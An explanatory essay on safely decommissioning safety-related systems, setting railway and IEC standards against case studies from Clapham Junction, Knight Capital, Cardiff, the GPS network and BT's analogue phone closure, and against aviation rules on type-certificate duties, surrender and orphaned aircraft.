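The European railway standard EN 50126-1 covers safety together with reliability, availability and maintainability. In the Slovenian edition, which has the same text (SIST, 2018), decommissioning is the last of 12 phases. Like the other phases, it has objectives, activities and deliverables, but these fit on one page, while the operation and maintenance phase takes about five. A 2015 draft also had headings for verification and validation tasks specific to decommissioning. The final text dropped them, so only the standard's general rules on checking apply.

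EN 50126-1 is for use by "railway duty holders and the railway suppliers". A duty holder is a company legally responsible for running part of the railway, such as the manager of the track and signals or a train operator. For example, a track manager might want to replace old *track circuits*, which detect trains by passing a current through the rails, with devices that count axles. The manager decides on the removal and knows how trains use the line, but the supplier knows how the signalling logic will react when the old input disappears, so neither can analyse the removal alone. The standard does not define an approval process, so the law and the companies' own rules determine who gives permission.

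Track circuits can also reveal many broken rails, because a break interrupts the current. Axle counters cannot, so a manager who checked only that the new devices worked with the signals would miss the loss. The European Union's railway agency, ERA, warns against such a narrow check in its *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022). *Safe integration* means fitting a part into the railway without making the whole unsafe, but people often wrongly take it to mean only that the parts are technically compatible. ERA treats it as part of risk management throughout the life of the railway and its components, including disposal and decommissioning.

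A company that meets EN 50126 and the other suitable railway standards does not also have to demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508. IEC (2025) takes the same position in IEC 62278-1, an international standard on the same process. For that company, the short phase 12 in effect replaces clause 7.17, so the railway's own safety management or the law has to cover anything phase 12 leaves out.

### Systems older than the standards

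Many protective systems now reaching the end of their lives predate all these rules. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, noted in its *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011) that most process plants dated from before 1998. Owners need not replace a *legacy system*, one installed before IEC 61508, just because of the standard. The association argues that applying the whole standard retrospectively would cost a lot and reduce risk very little. But before anyone changes or replaces a legacy system, it should generally undergo a functional safety assessment, which includes working out the SIL it needs.

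EN 50126-1 similarly exempts existing systems that are not modified. Taking out part of an old signalling system modifies what is left, so the standard would apply to the altered part as far as reasonably practicable. Removing the whole system is harder to classify, since nothing is left to modify.

The documents an assessment needs are often missing or wrong. Singh and Baggaley found that different teams had written the hazard studies for old offshore platforms at different times, with different templates and criteria for acceptable risk, which makes it hard to establish one baseline. Up-to-date drawings of the plant may not exist. *The Final Frontier*, an article by the testing and consultancy firm TÜV Rheinland, adds that the original designers and operators may have left, particularly after a long pause before decommissioning.

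Without records, an engineer looking at an unexplained trip cannot tell whether it guards against a serious hazard or one that disappeared years ago. Leaving it in place seems cautious, and owners often go further and copy every old function into a new system. Singh and Baggaley criticise this habit because it gradually produces a mismatch between the plant's hazards and its safety functions. Removing the trip on a guess is worse. Emerson would stop planning until someone has audited the system and updated its documents.

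The 61508 Association's guidance describes a way to rebuild the missing knowledge. Operators, maintenance staff and engineers meet in a workshop and list every hazard and every protective device, including purely mechanical ones such as relief valves. They start with all trips, because staff at many plants cannot readily tell which ones are safety-related. Each safety-related system then gets a *safety file* of drawings, test results and past changes, which may mean collecting papers that individuals have kept. If there is no recorded history, the group should support its judgement with engineering analysis and document that analysis. A later removal will be much easier if the owner does this while experienced operators still work at the plant.

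| Standard | Who acts | What it adds to IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511-1, clause 18 | plant owner | covers removal of a single safety function; required functions stay live during the work; effect on shared services; explicit re-validation |
| ISO 26262-7 | carmaker, planning for later dismantlers | planning for decommissioning alongside planning for production |
| SIST EN 50126-1, phase 12 | railway duty holders and suppliers | decommissioning within one process for safety, reliability, availability and maintainability |

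## How can removing a system cause an accident?

Removing a system can cause an accident in at least four ways. Workers may leave part of the system behind. Protection may lapse while the work is under way. The removal may set off a fault that nobody had noticed in another system. And people may have depended on the system without its owner knowing. Five cases illustrate these dangers: two on British railways, one at a share-trading firm, one in the GPS satellite network, and the closure of Britain's analogue telephone network. Some illustrate more than one.

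IEC 61508 governed none of these removals. The oldest took place ten years before the first edition, railways have their own standards, and IEC 61508 is not usually applied to share trading, satellite timing or telephony. Comparing the cases with clause 7.17, in the draft wording of IEC (1997), still helps to show which mistakes the clause's analysis, plan and log could have caught and which they would have missed.

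### Parts left behind: a signalling wire at Clapham Junction

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary train near Clapham Junction station in London, then veered right and hit an oncoming train that was carrying no passengers. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500, 69 of them seriously. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the government-appointed inquiry, traced the collision to wiring errors in a relay room beside the line.

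The railway detected trains with track circuits. When a stretch of track is empty, current in its rails keeps a relay (an electrically operated switch) closed. A train's wheels divert the current, so the relay opens and cuts off the supply that the signal behind the train needs to show anything but red. A broken wire or blown fuse has the same effect, so most faults stop trains.

The supply for one signal, WF138, should have passed through the relay for a section of track called DL. An old wire carried current around this relay. During resignalling work, a technician should have disconnected both ends of the wire, but disconnected only the relay end and left the other attached to the fuse. The loose end then touched its old terminal, so current flowed through the wire again and WF138 did not turn red when a train occupied the DL section. Trains ran less than two minutes apart in the rush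 hour, so a driver who trusted the signal had little chance of stopping in time.

Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, meaning a fault that leaves trains less protected. The inquiry described such a failure as "a contradiction of the whole philosophy of 'fail-safe' operation", according to RAILTARGET, a trade publication. The design guarded well against missing current, but a leftover wire adds current, so careless removal is more dangerous to this kind of system than a part that breaks.

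Hidden called testing "the last defence" and gave a chapter to its failure. *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction* (2017), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) on a later incident, lists four causes of the Clapham accident: informal working practices, key staff doing more than one job, excessive hours, and testing that staff signed off without the required checks.

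Under IEC 61508, the work at Clapham would count as a modification, because the signal stayed in use. Neither clause's impact analysis would have found the error, since an analyst would have studied the intended circuit, which did not include the old wire. A dismantling plan could have helped if it listed disconnecting each end of a wire as a separate task. A log would have helped less, because a technician who wrongly believed a wire was dead would have recorded it that way.

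Verification under clause 7.18 is the requirement that fits best, and it can be done by review, analysis or tests. At Clapham, a test would have missed the old wire if its loose end was clear of the terminal at the time, because the signal would have turned red correctly. Counting the wires at the fuse and comparing the number with the drawing would have exposed it whether or not it was touching anything.

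### Parts left behind: old trading code at Knight Capital

At the US share broker Knight Capital, the leftover part was software and the harm was financial. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated Knight's losses of 1 August 2012 and set out its findings in a settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that the trouble began nine years before the losses.

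Knight used an automatic program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still start it. In 2005, engineers moved the counting step to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would not stop once started.

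In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new scheme for small investors' orders. Knight's code for the scheme was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, technicians began installing the new code on eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

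On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market without counting the ones already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of all trades, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

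Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The attempt to fix the problem made it worse. While orders were still going out, engineers looking for the cause uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders carrying the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. This second removal is one of those that trigger a hidden fault elsewhere, and the engineers made it in minutes and under pressure.

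Clause 7.17 might have required nothing in 2003, when Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it in place. In 2005, the clause on modification would have required an impact analysis of moving the counter, and a thorough one would have listed Power Peg among the functions that used it. In 2012, a decommissioning plan naming all eight servers and a log with an entry for each would have shown that one had been missed. The SEC similarly concluded that a written procedure for a "simple double-check" could have prevented the events of that day.

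Neither the plan nor the log would have helped when Knight's staff uninstalled the new code. An engineer would need to know beforehand what each server would run once that code was removed, and the clause does not require the owner to plan for reversing a removal. The SEC also found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The equivalent in the boiler house would be an instruction to shut off the gas before looking for the cause.

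### Protection that lapses during the work: Cardiff East Junction

Points are movable rails that send a train onto one line or another. Signalling equipment normally monitors their position and lets a signal clear a train to proceed only when they are set correctly for it. In December 2016, the track owner, Network Rail, took some points at Cardiff out of use, which also ended the monitoring. It did not remove the last of the rails until several months later, and trains ran over that part of the line in the meantime.

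Network Rail closed lines around Cardiff Central station from 24 December to install new track and signals, and shut the old signal box at the start of the work. Two sets of points, 817A and 817B, formed a crossover between two lines that the new layout made redundant. Contractors were to take out 817B by 3 January and 817A at Easter. Until then, workers had to clamp and padlock the points in a safe position.

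Under the original plan, a few freight trains carrying fuel for a power station would use some lines from 29 to 31 December. Passenger operators then decided to run services too, so the half-finished layout had to be safe for passengers for three days.

Eight point ends needed securing, four at Cardiff East Junction and four about 16 km away at Miskin. RAIB found that the project had no single formal document that listed all eight correctly.

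| Document | Which of the disused points it covered |
|---|---|
| Commissioning plan, and the staff briefing copied from it | seven of the eight, with 817B missing |
| Track contractor's email of 28 December | 815B and 816, which affected its own work |
| Equipment list in the signal testers' plan | none of the four at Cardiff East Junction |
| Signalling plan used for the testing | showed the layout after Easter, with 817A and 817B already gone |
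| Project engineer's private checklist | all eight |

The construction manager thought the contractor's email listed all the points to be secured at Cardiff East. Around midnight on 28 December, he and his team secured points 815B and 816. He sent photographs to the tester in charge, who was responsible for confirming that the signalling was ready. A damaged cable had put the whole project behind schedule, and at 03:00 the senior project manager accepted a four-hour delay. He sent the construction manager to Miskin, where the team secured the other four points. At about 04:00 the construction manager confirmed that all the points were secure, although two were not.

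The tester signed a form stating that he had received confirmation for all disused points. He had not looked at the photographs, and the confirmation came from the man who had done the work, which broke Network Rail's rule on independent checking. The project engineer had earlier taken the task of checking the points away from the tester, thinking the tester had too much to do. The engineer did not give the task to anyone else, and the tester did not know about the change. Managers also cancelled two trial trains that would have run over the new layout before passenger trains did. Two people walked the track before it reopened, but only to look for forgotten tools.

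The line reopened at 07:50 on 29 December. At 08:36 a passenger train left platform 7 with a clear signal. The driver saw that points 817A would send him onto the wrong line and stopped about three metres short of them. If he had continued, the train would have crossed to a line that another train, bound for London, used about three minutes later. The new system used axle counters to detect trains, and his train could have run 115 metres beyond the far end of the crossover before the system registered it in the wrong place. Nobody was hurt, and services resumed at 09:05.

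Luck played a large part, because the sun had risen at 08:18 and a temporary limit of 15 mph was in force. Drivers are not responsible for checking points once they have a clear signal, and they can't check them in darkness or at speed. The signaller could not find the points on his screen, which showed the layout planned for Easter because changing the display for the intermediate stage would have been expensive. He was able to work out where the train was because he had spent nine years in the old signal box. After the incident, key members of the project team still maintained that the points had ceased to exist when they were decommissioned.

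RAIB considered fatigue a possible cause. The construction manager was on his first night shift after seven day shifts in a row, and the site's incomplete records list 250 shifts of 12 hours or longer over ten days. More than eight years after the investigation, the rail regulator wrote to confirm that it had closed the recommendation that Network Rail review fatigue (Stewart, 2026, *RAIB Report*).

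At Cardiff, clause 7.17 would have required an impact analysis covering the three days between stages, and a plan from the owner for closing down the points and their monitoring. RAIB found that the project had documented very little of its decommissioning work. A full list of the disused points, naming the person responsible for each, would probably have been enough.

But Network Rail already had stricter rules than clause 7.17. Its standards required an accurate signalling plan each time the railway reopened and a detailed record of any disused equipment that had to stay in place. The team followed neither requirement. Another general requirement for a plan would have added little, because staff relied on conversations and on trust between colleagues who had worked together for years. They also concentrated on the new equipment and recorded no assessment of the risk from the old equipment.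 An outside body did assess the project's safety, much as clause 8 of IEC 61508 requires, but RAIB found no evidence that it had considered how the team would deal with redundant equipment.

Another accident happened at London Waterloo in 2017 because points were left unsecured, although the project team had decided to secure them. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) expresses concern that some of the lessons of Clapham "may be fading from the railway industry's collective memory".

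### A hidden fault elsewhere: GPS satellite SVN 23

GPS satellites broadcast their own time scale, along with a small correction that lets receivers work out Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of legal time in most countries. Navigation does not need the correction, but equipment that uses GPS as a precise clock often does. On 25 January 2016, the US Air Force retired SVN 23, the oldest satellite in the system. *GPS Was Out For Some Yesterday* (2016), by the RNT Foundation, a group that follows navigation and timing systems, describes this as a supposedly routine decommissioning, with the satellite going out of service at 22:00 GMT.

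Less than an hour and a half later, at 23:26, another satellite began to broadcast a wrong correction. By 07:46 the next morning, 15 satellites had done so. Operators normally send fresh data to each satellite about once a day, so each routine upload carried the error to one more. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, reconstructed what the satellites sent. Leaving out whole seconds, a receiver calculates the correction like this:

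correction = fixed offset + drift rate × time since the reference date

The faulty data gave an offset of −13.70 microseconds (millionths of a second) and a drift rate of 0.0000000000000124 seconds per second. The reference date was 11 May 2014. By the start of 26 January 2016, 625 days or 54 million seconds had passed, so the drift came to 0.67 microseconds:

−13.70 + 0.67 ≈ −13.0 microseconds

The correct figure that day was about −0.002 microseconds. GPS operators commit to keeping the error in the correction within 0.04 microseconds 95% of the time, and this error was more than 300 times that limit.

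Some users noticed the fault immediately, while others never did. Timing receivers from at least eight manufacturers failed, according to the RNT Foundation, although backup atomic clocks seem to have compensated for most of these failures. Many other receivers rejected the faulty data. Each set of correction data is valid for six days, so a receiver that checked the reference date could detect that this set had expired in May 2014. Kovach and colleagues also found that every user could still receive at least one correct set throughout. Whether the fault harmed a user therefore depended on a check in the user's own receiver, which the satellite operators did not control.

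In a statement reprinted in the RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016), the Air Force attributed the error to ground software and said the change occurred when SVN 23 left the constellation. According to a presentation by the operators, the 2d Space Operations Squadron, the software had no alarm for this value. Users' complaints led to the investigation, and the Air Force confirmed the problem at 07:49 GMT, more than eight hours after the first faulty broadcast. The operators then needed two and a half hours for a workaround and another hour and a half to correct all 15 satellites. They later installed a software fix to remove the trigger.

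If the GPS system were within the standard's scope, the impact analysis would surely have to treat the remaining satellites as adjacent equipment, because they all get their data from the same ground software. But the software was not supposed to change the other satellites' time signals when one was retired, so an analyst working from design documents would probably not have expected it to. A trial run on a copy of the ground system, with SVN 23 removed, might have revealed the fault, but the clause does not require such a trial.

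The duty to return to an earlier phase would not have helped, because it applies only once somebody has identified an effect on safety. Verification after the removal had a better chance, because an operator who compared the broadcast values with the expected ones that evening could have stopped the uploads after one or two satellites. The chronological log would also have helped an investigator match the first bad broadcast with the removal just before it. A hidden fault is hard to find by analysis, so the owner has to watch the rest of the system closely for a day or two after the removal, including values that have never gone wrong before.

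### Dependants the owner does not know: the analogue telephone network

In Britain many frail people have a telecare alarm, typically a button on a cord or wristband that they press to call a monitoring centre if they fall or feel ill. Older alarms use analogue telephone lines. BT, the former state telephone company, is closing the public switched telephone network (PSTN), which carries those lines, and moving customers to digital landlines that run over the internet. Burglar alarms and door entry systems also use the old network.

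BT has good reasons for the closure. The equipment is old, and the consumer group Which? describes it as prohibitively expensive to maintain. Old exchanges also fail more often and their parts become harder to find, so keeping them running gradually endangers the people whose alarms depend on them. Closing them early would put people at risk more suddenly, because some alarms will not work on a digital line.

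The industry announced its plans in 2017 and set a deadline of December 2025. Companies moved millions of households between 2021 and 2023. In December 2023 they paused some transfers after reports involving telecare users, according to *BT Digital Switchover Timeline 2026* by Phonely, which sells digital phone services. Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines* confirms the industry-wide pause and that the government introduced a charter to protect vulnerable customers. BT then extended the deadline by thirteen months, to 31 January 2027.

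In 2026, the final closure of the old phone network was still due in January 2027. ISPreview (2026), a website on British internet and phone services, gave that date in March, and BT repeated it in a notice of 2 June, which appears in Holt Parish Council's *BT's Don't Put Off the Switch Campaign* (2026). By June, over three million households had moved to BT's digital service. In December 2024, the telecoms regulator Ofcom had put the number of residential customers still on the old network at about 5.2 million, or 27%.

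BT and the other companies know which lines they are closing, but not what people have plugged into them. Councils supply many of the alarms, and others come from housing associations, charities or shops, so BT has to ask these organisations for their lists of users. It has worked with an advisory group of charities since 2022, and 99% of local authorities have signed agreements to share data that help identify telecare users, according to the Rural Services Network's *Over 3 Million UK Households Move To Digital Landlines*. That doesn't mean 99% of users can be identified, because someone whose daughter bought an alarm online may be on no council's list.

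Other evidence of readiness is patchy. The health department commissioned a survey of councils in May 2025 on how prepared their telecare services were, and the Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* reports that only about 42% of the larger authorities replied. The rest may have the most left to do, or they may just have been busy. Phonely's survey of people over 50, as ISPreview reported it, found that 58.7% were unaware of the closure and another 14.8% planned to wait until they were forced to switch. Phonely benefits from publicity about the deadline, and the survey covered older people in general, only some of whom have alarms. Even if its figures are double the true ones, many people will be switching late, with little time to find out that their alarm calls no longer get through.

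An alarm that calls for help over the telephone line could count as adjacent equipment, so the impact analysis under clause 7.17 might have to cover it. But the analyst can assess only the alarms that BT has been told about, and the clause doesn't require the owner to look for others. Nor does it require the owner to give notice, which is how most unknown users would learn that they had to act. On a strict reading of the 2010 definition, the telephone network is not a safety-related system, because nobody assigned it a protective role. The alarm's supplier assigned that role to the alarm, which relied on a line the supplier did not own.

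The rule that permission must depend on the results of the analysis fits better. The pause in 2023 and the new deadline had much the same effect as that rule, because companies stopped the work when they learned that it was putting people at risk. But they learned this from reports about telecare users, after millions of households had already moved. An analysis before the first transfer, as clause 7.17 requires, might have led them to test each common type of alarm on a digital line in advance, but it could not have given them the names and addresses of the owners.

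The clause does not mention the practical measures that would help those people. An engineer who installs a digital line can ask whether anyone in the house has an alarm, then press its button to check that the monitoring centre answers. The company can also keep the old line available for a few weeks, so that it can reconnect a customer whose alarm has failed. Once the old exchange closes, reconnection is impossible, and a fault in an untested alarm may not be discovered until its owner falls and needs help.

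## What is still owed when an aircraft type leaves service?

When BT planned to close its analogue network, it had to ask councils and charities to find out who depended on the lines. Aviation authorities know more about who is affected, because every civil aircraft is on some country's register. The company responsible for an aircraft's design keeps legal duties towards the aircraft already sold, even after production ends.

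A *type certificate* is the authority's approval of an aircraft design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it. When an owner stores one aircraft, scraps it or gives it to a museum, the others of its type can stay in service. An airline may retire its whole fleet of a type while other airlines keep theirs or buy the retired ones. The design's owner can end support by giving up the type certificate or stopping the work that goes with it, which affects every aircraft of the type, whoever owns it.

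### The duties of the certificate holder

Under CAA's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity*, the British version of a European rule, a type certificate stays valid indefinitely as long as the holder complies with the rules and nobody surrenders or revokes the certificate. The holder's duties therefore have no end date either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists them in an internal instruction, *Transfer, surrender, limitation, suspension and revocation of a product related certificate* (2025).

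The holder must run a system for collecting reports of failures and defects. If a mechanic finds a crack in a wing fitting, the airline reports it, and the holder's engineers check whether other airlines have found similar cracks and whether the crack could endanger a flight. If it could, they have to tell the authority. The holder is usually the only organisation that receives reports from every operator, so it may be the only one able to notice when several airlines have each found the same kind of crack.

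The holder also issues instructions for continued airworthiness, which are the manuals, inspection intervals and life limits that mechanics work to, and must keep them up to date. It must also keep the design records and look after the integrity of aeroplane structures as they age.

When an authority finds an unsafe condition in a type, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order that identifies the condition and the affected aircraft and sets the required action and a deadline. The holder, rather than the authority, normally proposes the repair and supplies the instructions. A holder can also recommend an inspection on its own initiative. An airline may generally decline a recommendation, but it can't legally fly an aircraft that does not comply with a directive.

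### The state of design and the state of registry

Annex 8 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation divides the work between two governments. The *state of design* has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the type design. The *state of registry* is the country whose register lists the particular aircraft.

The state of design has to send safety information about the type to every country where it knows such aircraft are registered. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for types designed in the United States. The state of registry issues the airworthiness certificate, decides whether to adopt the state of design's directives or impose its own, and judges whether an individual aircraft is still fit to fly. It also tells the state of design when it first registers an aircraft of the type, so that it will receive the safety information.

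For an Airbus on the American register, EASA would send the warning and the FAA would make it binding on the American owner. If the aircraft is sold to a Brazilian airline, the Brazilian authority takes over the FAA's part, while Airbus and EASA keep theirs. The type certificate holder's duties therefore do not depend on who originally bought the aircraft.

### The MD-11 after Louisville

On 4 November 2025, a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into buildings near the airport. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The aircraft was an MD-11, a three-engined type made by McDonnell Douglas. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, according to TAG24's *Cargo plane involved in fatal Louisville crash cleared for return to flight*, and took on its duties for the design.

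The failure began in the pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing. A steel bearing sits inside metal lugs at the rear of the pylon, and mechanics can't see it properly without removing the engine. Operators had reported at least ten failures of these bearings or the parts around them before the crash (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). Boeing had developed an improved inspection and put it in the maintenance manual, but never added it to the federally approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it compulsory.

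Boeing also asked the FAA to lengthen the interval between the existing inspections, so that airlines could do more of their heavy maintenance in one visit. The FAA agreed. The interval is counted in cycles, each of which is one take-off and landing:

| | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Original inspection limit | 19,900 |
| Aircraft that crashed | 21,043 |
| Extended inspection limit | 29,260 |

The aircraft was 1,143 cycles past the old limit and 8,217 short of the new one. Boeing had received seven of the ten reports before it asked for the extension, and they concerned aircraft well short of even the old limit. An inspection at 19,900 cycles might not have saved the aircraft, because the company that maintained it told investigators that UPS required mechanics to look only for corrosion, not for signs of bearing failure.

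UPS argues that it relied on Boeing's statements that a bearing failure would not endanger the flight and that existing inspections were sufficient. UPS has an obvious interest in that argument, but Boeing and FAA officials conceded at hearings in May 2026 that they had misunderstood the risk. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all share some responsibility. LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board had not published its final report by the first anniversary.

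The reports arrived as required in this case, and the mistake was in judging what they meant. A duty to collect evidence gives limited protection if the company and its regulator share a wrong belief about the consequences of a failure.

The grounding came quickly. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 8 November that kept MD-11s on the ground until operators had inspected the pylons, and later extended it to the DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, as CAPA's *FedEx working with Boeing and FAA to return MD-11s to service* (2026) records. The operators then made different choices:

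- UPS retired its entire fleet. It had been phasing the type out since 2023, and its chief executive announced in January 2026 that it would speed this up.
- FedEx retired five MD-11s and kept 29. It had earlier postponed the type's retirement from 2028 to 2032 because it wanted the capacity, according to FreightWaves' *More FedEx MD-11 cargo jets return to service, others are retired*.
- Western Global, a smaller cargo airline, had returned two to service by June 2026, on military contracts.

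Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey asked the FAA in April to ground the type permanently. In May the agency instead approved Boeing's procedure for returning it to service. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx and Boeing had developed a new part together. FedEx shipped pylons from wherever its aircraft were parked to its workshops in Memphis and Indianapolis. FedEx estimated that the grounding could cost up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. The first two aircraft flew on 10 May, and most of the 29 were back in service by 30 September.

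Operators now have to replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles. Assuming two flights a day, that is about five and a half years, so a FedEx MD-11 repaired in 2026 may need at most one more replacement before it retires. In late November 2026 a FedEx MD-11 overran a runway in Miami, and investigators do not yet know why, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). If they find a fault in the design, Boeing will have to deal with that too.

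Boeing delivered the last MD-11 in 2001. A quarter of a century later it had to help design a new part for the type, because its duties last as long as any of the aircraft are flying. UPS's decision to stop flying the MD-11 did not reduce those duties while FedEx and Western Global kept flying it. A nuclear licence instead binds its holder to a site. In the case of AI, users of a served model have no copy of their own to keep running.

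### Transferring or surrendering a certificate

A holder that no longer wants these duties can pass them to another company. In Europe the new holder must show that it can do the work, normally by having EASA's approval as a design organisation. The new holder becomes responsible for every aircraft built under the certificate, including those built decades earlier by another company.

Before agreeing to a transfer, EASA checks that the old holder has handed over all the data, which covers the design, the evidence that it met the rules, the manuals, and the history of defects and directives. It also checks that any unresolved safety problem moves to the new holder. It can refuse the transfer if the new holder isn't capable of taking over. If the certificate moves to another country, the role of state of design may move with it, and the two authorities have to agree on the handover. Some transfers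 only move a certificate within a group, such as the four type certificates in EASA's notices for 2026 that went from Daher Aerospace to Daher Aircraft.

*Surrender* means the holder gives up the certificate. A holder might do this because it is bankrupt or because no aircraft of the type are still in service. If some still are, EASA requires the holder to send a list of the operators it knows of. EASA then publishes the intended surrender, invites comments and waits at least 15 working days before the surrender takes effect. During that time another company can offer to take over the certificate.

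American rules differ most in what happens to aircraft in service. FAA Order 8110.120 (2015) instructs staff to first encourage the holder to transfer the type certificate, because surrender usually leaves owners unable to get data or technical help. A holder that still wants to surrender it must give the FAA the entire design, with test reports and manuals. The FAA doesn't treat the certificate as surrendered until it has received all of this.

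| After a surrender | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness certificates of existing aircraft | become invalid | stay valid |
| Production of more aircraft | prohibited | prohibited |
| Change of mind | a transfer to a new holder is still possible | surrender is final; a new applicant needs a new type certificate under current rules |

The American rule protects owners from losing the use of an aircraft when a company they have no influence over closes. This may be reasonable for a small aeroplane with a simple structure that a competent mechanic can understand from the manuals. It is harder to justify for an airliner. The FAA becomes custodian of the certificate but does not take over the holder's work, so if it finds an unsafe condition, there may be nobody to design a repair. The FAA warns holders that a later directive could ground the fleet. Under the European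 rule, owners lose the use of the aircraft at once, before anyone has found a fault.

Surrendering a type certificate does not release an American holder from civil liability for the design. The United States also remains the state of design under Annex 8, and the FAA must keep sending safety information to other countries.

### Types with no holder

A type whose certificate has no holder is called an *orphan*. A type can become an orphan without its holder surrendering the certificate, for example when the company goes bankrupt or stops meeting its obligations. EASA then suspends the certificate, looks for a new holder, and eventually revokes the certificate if nobody comes forward within a reasonable time. It is cautious about revoking certificates because revocation can't be undone.

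An orphan aircraft in Europe can fly only on a *permit to fly*, a limited permission for non-commercial flying. EASA's policy is to approve the conditions for a permit as an exception, after a conservative assessment that includes EASA's own exposure to risk. Owners cannot move the aircraft from one European register to another. They still have to report defects, but without a type-certificate holder, EASA may have no remedy except to order the faulty part or the aircraft out of service.

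The consequences are milder when only an engine or propeller loses its certificate holder. The aircraft can keep flying if its own certificate holder confirms it can support that part too. When a modification loses its certificate holder, such as a different autopilot fitted under a *supplemental type certificate*, the aircraft's certificate remains valid and existing installations can stay, but nobody may install more.

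A type certificate can be suspended for reasons unrelated to the aircraft's condition, as when EASA suspended those of Russian manufacturers in response to the invasion of Ukraine.

For an American owner of an orphaned aircraft, the difficulty is getting the drawings. The aircraft may legally fly, and the FAA may have the drawings on file, but they are a company's commercial property. In its *Notice of Intent To Designate as Abandoned North American Flying Service*, which concerned an engine installation for a small Aeronca aeroplane, the FAA explains that freedom-of-information law does not let it release such data without the data owner's permission.

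Congress created an exception in 2012. The statute, as published by GovInfo (2019), allows the FAA to release engineering data without consent if all of these conditions hold:

- The certificate has been inactive for at least three years, or less if the FAA needs to shorten the period to deal with an unsafe condition.
- The FAA has searched with due diligence and cannot find the owner or the owner's heir.
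- Releasing the data will enhance aviation safety.

The FAA begins its search by sending a registered letter to the last known address and waiting 60 days for a reply. It then publishes a notice and waits another 180 days. If nobody replies, the search takes about eight months, on top of the years of inactivity. Recipients of the data may use it to maintain an aircraft or improve the product, but not to apply for a new type certificate. The release includes drawings and specifications, but not test reports or calculations. An owner could therefore make a bracket to the original dimensions without knowing how much load the original engineers had shown it could carry.

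The exception can cover many certificates at once. PolicyRisk's *FAA Abandons 765 Airplane Certs from Unreachable Century Flight Systems*, a summary of an official notice, reports that the FAA intended to declare 765 supplemental certificates from one company abandoned unless someone responded by 15 September 2026.

The statute applies only when the FAA cannot find the certificate's owner. A company that surrenders its certificate properly may refuse permission to release the data, and under the FAA's order the agency then keeps the files for its own use. Aircraft owners can therefore be worse off when the company has followed the procedure than when it has vanished. Requiring companies to grant permission as a condition of surrender would fix this, although they might object that the drawings contain trade secrets they use in other products.

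### Concorde in 2003

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British and French companies built together, stopped flying while its aircraft were still serviceable. On 10 April 2003 British Airways and Air France announced that they would retire it. Air France ended passenger flights on 31 May and British Airways on 24 October.

British Airways gave commercial reasons for retiring Concorde. Revenue was falling, and Airbus, which had inherited the design from the original makers, had said that the ageing aircraft would need a more expensive maintenance programme. Airbus presented the retirement as the airlines' decision, which it respected. Some of Concorde's supporters say instead that Air France wanted to stop, Airbus did not want to support the type for a single customer, and British Airways had little choice.

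Both accounts are plausible because much of the cost of support is fixed. The holder needs engineers, test facilities and suppliers however few aircraft there are. Suppose support costs £20 million a year, an invented figure. For a fleet of 300, that is about £67,000 per aircraft. The two airlines had twelve Concordes between them, not all in flying condition, so the cost would be about £1.7 million each. If Air France leaves with its five, the cost for each of British Airways' seven rises to about £2.9 million.

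Once Airbus withdrew, the airlines would have had no way to fix another serious defect in Concorde. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris and killed 113 people. The authorities grounded the type, and it did not carry passengers again until November 2001, after engineers had added linings to the fuel tanks and the airlines had fitted tougher tyres. Somebody with the original data had to design these changes and show the authorities that they worked.

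Virgin Atlantic offered to buy British Airways' Concordes, and British Airways refused. To fly them, Virgin would also have needed a company willing to take responsibility for the design, with Airbus's drawings and test evidence, and with engineers who understood a type unlike any other airliner. Without such a company, the British and French authorities had no basis for keeping the aircraft certified to carry passengers. A permit to fly would not have helped Virgin, because it does not allow commercial flights.

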